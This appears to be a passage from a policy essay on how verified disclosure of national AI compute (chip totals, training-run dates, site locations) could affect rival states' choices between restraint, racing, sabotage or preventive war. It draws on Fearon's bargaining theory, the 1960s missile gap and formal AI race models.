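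In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney suggest that a state that would rather win could instead protect its data centres, threaten massive retaliation and deliberately make its progress hard to judge. They call this risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM without close coordination. They also doubt that destroying a data centre would achieve much, since the developer could rebuild it or train elsewhere. A reader defending MAIM replied that states that valued stability could agree to keep their compute centralised and disclose its amount, location and use. States that still hoped for a decisive lead would have little reason to agree.

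The dates of training runs matter more than the sites in this dispute, because they show how long a threat would remain useful. The rival in the specimen would learn on 1 March that a run at Site 2 would last until 30 May, and pressure during those 90 days might persuade the state to stop it. Once the run finishes, the developer can copy the model to other sites, so threatening Site 2 would no longer stop anyone from getting the model. Without the declaration, the rival might not know about the run until the model came out, months after training had ended.

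Even so, the dates rank only fourth. The declared run is about the size of one xAI completed in 2025, and nothing in the declaration shows that it would produce a dangerous model. A rival is unlikely to risk a war over a run that looks ordinary. It might speed up its own next release instead, which costs less and can begin the same day. If the run were ten times larger than any before it, or if the two governments had agreed that such runs were a threat, its start date would rank near the top of the table.

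### How detail and delay change the ranking

The ranking assumes full and immediate disclosure. Negotiators can choose how precise each figure is and when the rival gets it, and those choices can determine whether disclosing it is dangerous.

| Fact | A safer form | A more dangerous form |
|---|---|---|
| National total | "Under the cap" | Current numbers by chip type and site |
| Growth | One figure a year | Every shipment, within days |
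| Training run | "No run exceeded the limit this year" | Site, chips and dates on the first day |
| Location | The region | The building and what it depends on |
| Spare capacity | A yearly average | Today's figure |
| Military use | A share of the national total | A list of sites |

Delaying the release of totals works well because compute stocks grow so fast. If the specimen's stock kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year, a total released three months late would understate the current stock by a factor of 2.5^0.25, or about 1.26. A total released a year late would be too low by a factor of 2.5, which is nearly as wide as the range in ChinaTalk's estimate of China's compute. The rival could correct for the delay by assuming growth had continued, but it would then be relying on a forecast again.

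A total released late cannot be used to enforce a cap, since the state could exceed the limit for a year before anyone found out. The two governments could instead have inspectors report immediately whether the state was under the cap and release the number later. But if the state's total was growing quickly towards the cap, a change in the inspectors' report would reveal to the rival the exact day the state crossed it.

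Disclosing training runs is harder because a report that reached the rival after the model's release would give it no warning and no chance to apply pressure, but would also arrive too late to stop a forbidden run. The state could hand over a sealed declaration on the first day and let the rival open it after the release, which would show whether the state had told the truth from the start. Inspectors would still have to check the run while it was under way, and the rival would have to trust them to object in time. Even late reports would reveal how often the state starts a large run.

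A low-ranked fact can become more important when it is disclosed in more detail, even if no new category of data is added. A rival would learn little about a crisis from annual growth figures, but a transfer log updated daily might show 100,000 H100e moving from Site 1 to a site run by the defence ministry. The rival would interpret that much as it would troops moving towards a border. The move might be routine, but the rival's officials would have to decide what to do before they knew whether it was.

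In other cases, detail reassures the rival. If a state disclosed only that it had a million H100e, the rival might assume the worst use for every chip. If the state also showed that 400,000 of them were serving foreign customers under long contracts, the rival would have less to fear, and the state would have revealed little that could help an attacker. But the rival would also learn that the state could use those chips as spare capacity in a crisis only by breaking the contracts.

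Delaying disclosure doesn't protect facts about buildings, because a floor plan or repair time that an inspector noted last year will probably still be accurate next year. A rival could keep this information for a conflict that neither side yet expects.

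## How a rival acts on what it learns

A rival that receives the specimen declaration will compare its own position with the declaring state's. It could then hold back, speed up its own programme or try to stop the other state's. Scholars disagree about which response becomes more likely when the rival has better information.

### How secrets can cause wars

War costs both sides something, so two governments that agree on how a war would end should prefer to settle on those terms without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why they sometimes fight anyway. He imagines two states dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth $30 to each state on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

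If each state is certain that it would win, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 can give both that much. Fearon argues that rational governments with the same information would make the same forecast, so this disagreement must come from something one of them is hiding. They could end the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each gains by bluffing, and some strengths help a state only while they stay secret.

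His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his country a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia would not have believed Japanese claims about these advantages, and explaining the plan of attack would have ruined it.

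Inspectors can confirm a chip count that a rival would otherwise dismiss as a boast. But verification doesn't help when the most persuasive facts, such as a state's spare capacity, are also the ones an enemy could exploit.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by claiming that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

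American intelligence agencies had little evidence either way. In the August 1960 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, they admitted that they couldn't positively identify any operational launch site apart from the test range, so they relied partly on what they knew of Soviet strategy and production habits. They also calculated how many missiles a Soviet planner would need to cripple American bomber bases, but the answers varied too much to be useful. They drew up three possible Soviet programmes and disagreed about which was closest to the truth.

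The table gives their 1960 forecasts and the September 1961 estimates that replaced them. The 1960 forecasts for mid-1961 come from *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, a May 1961 memorandum.

| Source and date | Soviet ICBM launchers in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
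| Joint estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | About 50 | About 250 |

The agencies credited "new information" for the revision in the National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), but censors removed the lines that named its source. Historians usually credit photographs from the first American spy satellites. Gresham, a writer on military history, adds that some of the material came from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

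Even the new estimate was probably too high. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, report that the Soviet Union had only 4 ICBMs in 1961, while the United States had 40. They think a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the race. But Khrushchev wanted the United States to believe it was behind, and a true disclosure would have exposed his bluff.

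The buildup continued after the correction, which weakens the case that accurate information calms rivals. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s were then too low and failed to foresee how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed the American force. Each side had accurate counts of the other's forces, but those counts didn't reveal what the other would do next.

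A verified chip total would also correct a smaller error than the one in the CIA's 1960 forecast for mid-1961. That forecast was 6 to 15 times the estimate that replaced it, while the top of ChinaTalk's range for China's compute is about 2.7 times the bottom. Outsiders know far less about training schedules and military use, so verified data on those could correct a larger error.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects essays with conflicting views on what this means for AI. Kreps, a political scientist, argues that the dangerous time is the period before very capable AI arrives, when each government has to guess how close the other is. She prefers fast development that rivals can follow through test results and compute records to slow development in secret. She concedes that a state that opens up while its rival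 stays closed could be at a disadvantage.

Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thinks speed is dangerous because it leads competitors to skimp on safety. He notes that outside testing of new models now takes days or weeks, whereas companies sometimes used to hold models back for months. Under their safety policies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind may also relax their safeguards if others do. If he is right, the effect of a disclosure depends on whether it makes competitors feel more rushed.

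### When knowing more makes racing riskier

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, then chooses its precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose precautions of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

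The team that builds a working AI gets a payoff of 1, and every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, each losing team gets 1 minus its enmity towards the winner. At an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more for winning the race than cutting corners on safety does.

The model compares three information conditions. Teams may know nobody's capability, including their own, or only their own, or everybody's. The formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

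| Setting | Nobody's capability known | Only their own known | Everybody's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When the teams are bitter enemies and µ is high, telling each team about the other raises the risk from 33% to 42%. When they are less hostile and µ is low, it reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. Risk is lowest when teams know nothing, but governments can't return to that condition once they have a fair idea of their own strength.

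The risk varies widely from race to race around the 42% average. In the first setting, a team with a capability of 1 chooses precautions of 0.5 if it knows only its own capability. If it learns that the other team's capability is 0, it can take full precautions and still win. If it learns that the other team is at 0.9, it cuts its precautions to 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises to 90%. The gap in this setting is wide enough for complete safety in a quarter of races, and the average risk in the rest is about 56%.

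Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and their result depends on how much luck there is. They use a number m, called decisiveness, to measure how strongly a lead in performance affects the odds of winning. A state that leads by 0.5 wins 62% of the time when m is 1 and 95% of the time when m is 6.

In the model, at an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6, and more dangerous above it. Luck matters more when m is low, so cutting corners adds little to a state's chance of winning. Two states that know they are equally capable therefore raise their precautions quickly as m falls. A state that knows only its own capability responds more slowly, so some weak states keep taking large risks.

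The early work on the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly well how long the work would take, and the race became much more intense. Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that decisiveness is hard to measure. They chose their historical cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

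### Three readings of the specimen

The state declares that it has a million H100e. How the rival interprets this depends on whether its own stock is, say, 5 million, 1 million or 200,000.

At 5 million, the rival learns that it is far ahead. Under both models, restraint is the better choice, since a leader with a wide margin doesn't need to cut corners. The rival could spend longer testing its next AI model and still expect to release the better one. It would be less relaxed after reading the growth figures, because if its own stock stopped growing while the state's kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the state would catch up in about 21 months.

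A rival with 1 million H100e learns that it is level with the declaring country, and speeding up becomes more attractive. It could match the declared run with 200,000 of its own H100e, or start a larger run and shorten its safety tests. The United States reacted similarly in the space race. American officials had underestimated Soviet progress, but after the Soviet Union put the first satellite in orbit in October 1957, they made their own delayed programme a priority and launched a satellite within four months.

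The models differ most on what rivals do when the data shows a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two level teams with full information take almost no precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect this only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. Chip totals are a poor guide to who will have the best model, so a small lead in chips is probably not very decisive. Exchanging totals would therefore do less harm than exchanging details of methods. But governments may believe that a small lead in chips is decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that a state might take fewer precautions because it believes its rival sees the race as decisive, even if the state itself doesn't.

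With 200,000 H100e, the rival learns that it is far behind, and in both models it has little reason to gamble on catching up. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain why countries that could build nuclear weapons, such as Argentina and Brazil, don't try. North Korea did try, which they attribute to greater enmity.

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, gives enmity a larger role. When hostility is only moderate, or the competitor that is behind is weak, that competitor doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that in this model a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The Soviet Union after 1961 also fits the more pessimistic view. Its leaders knew how few ICBMs they had, and they spent heavily to catch up.

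A deal could change this choice. *The IAEA Solution* also models a technology race, in which the side that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the deal holds depends partly on the size of the gap between the two sides, so verified data could help negotiators tell whether a deal is possible.

### The temptation to act early

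Fearon also explained preventive action, which follows a different logic. Two states can agree on how strong each is and still fight if one is gaining strength. The rising state can promise not to use its future strength to demand more, but nobody can hold it to that promise. The declining state might therefore attack now, mainly because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later.

The condition is simple when power shifts once and then stays put. As in the earlier example, each period counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so everything in dispute is worth 10 in total. Let p₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now, p₂ its chance from the next period on, and c the cost of war to the declining state. The declining state attacks if

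0.9 × p₂ − p₁ > 0.01 × c

This already accounts for the rising state offering everything in dispute for the current period. Suppose the rival would lose 2, a fifth of the total, by going to war, and that the example state is the one rising. The starting probabilities below are invented.

| Rival's own stock | What the race models favour | When preventive war would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million H100e | Restraint | If the state's chance of winning will rise from 20% to more than 24% |
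| 1 million H100e | Acceleration, if small leads decide the race | If it will rise from 50% to more than 58% |
| 200,000 H100e | Restraint, unless enmity is high | Never, if the state's chance is already 80% |

In the last row, war is worth 20% of 10 minus the cost of 2, or zero, so the rival can do better by accepting one period of good terms. In Fearon's model, then, the rival with the most reason to attack is one that is ahead and losing its lead. In the race models, the same rival would be the safest, because those models hold each side's capability fixed.

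A level rival would never attack if war cost it more than 4, or two-fifths of everything in dispute, and a nuclear war would cost far more. In his essay for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that advanced AI won't let a state reliably destroy a nuclear power's weapons or defend itself perfectly against them, so even a huge lead wouldn't make invasion safe. In the same collection, Karl Mueller warns that leaders might act on a false belief that AI had made such a strike or defense possible. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that states' inability to make binding promises creates a significant risk of war before one of them develops superintelligence.

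A rival would lose less by attempting sabotage than by going to war, so one that is far behind might attempt sabotage where it would never invade. The formula doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the winner of a war gets everything permanently, while sabotage may only delay a project. The strategists who want to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage assume that such a delay would be enough.

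Verification could also make preventive action less attractive. Fearon notes that a rising state may have good reason to limit its own growing strength, because this could save it from attack. A cap on compute would be one way to do this, and inspections would let the rival see that the shift it feared wasn't happening. Publishing a growth figure without any cap might instead make preventive action more attractive.

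### What the race models leave out

Both race models assume that the race ends when one side gets the technology and the other loses. AI development has had no such end point so far. Companies release new AI models every few months, and a lead in quality seldom lasts long. A state that loses one round can compete in the next, so it has less reason to risk a disaster to win any one round. The assumption fits better if the first superintelligence would give its owner a lasting advantage, as some strategists expect.

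The loser of a race can also cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues test a version of their model in which the loser's precautions count too, and the race becomes more dangerous under all three information conditions. Each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. This version is probably closer to real AI development, because developers who are behind still train and release powerful models.

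In both models, the competitor that knows its own strength also chooses its own precautions. In AI, companies make most of those choices, and several companies may share a country's compute. In the first setting of Armstrong and colleagues' model, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk with full information from 42% to 67%. If a country declared a single total for all its companies, the declaration would hide the competition among them from the rival, though the companies would still be under pressure from it.

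A chip count also doesn't provide the full knowledge that the models assume. Verification would show the rival how much compute the state has, but the state's methods, data and unreleased AI models would stay private. Neither model covers this case, which falls between private and public information.

The models also leave out agreements, so each team chooses its precautions freely and nobody can enforce a limit on the race. The models therefore apply most directly when both sides exchange information but keep training, as with the reciprocal warnings that Daley describes. If an agreement to exchange information also limited the size of training runs, two evenly matched states would have less to gain by hurrying. They could still skip precautions on runs below the limit, and a compute inspector would be unlikely to notice.
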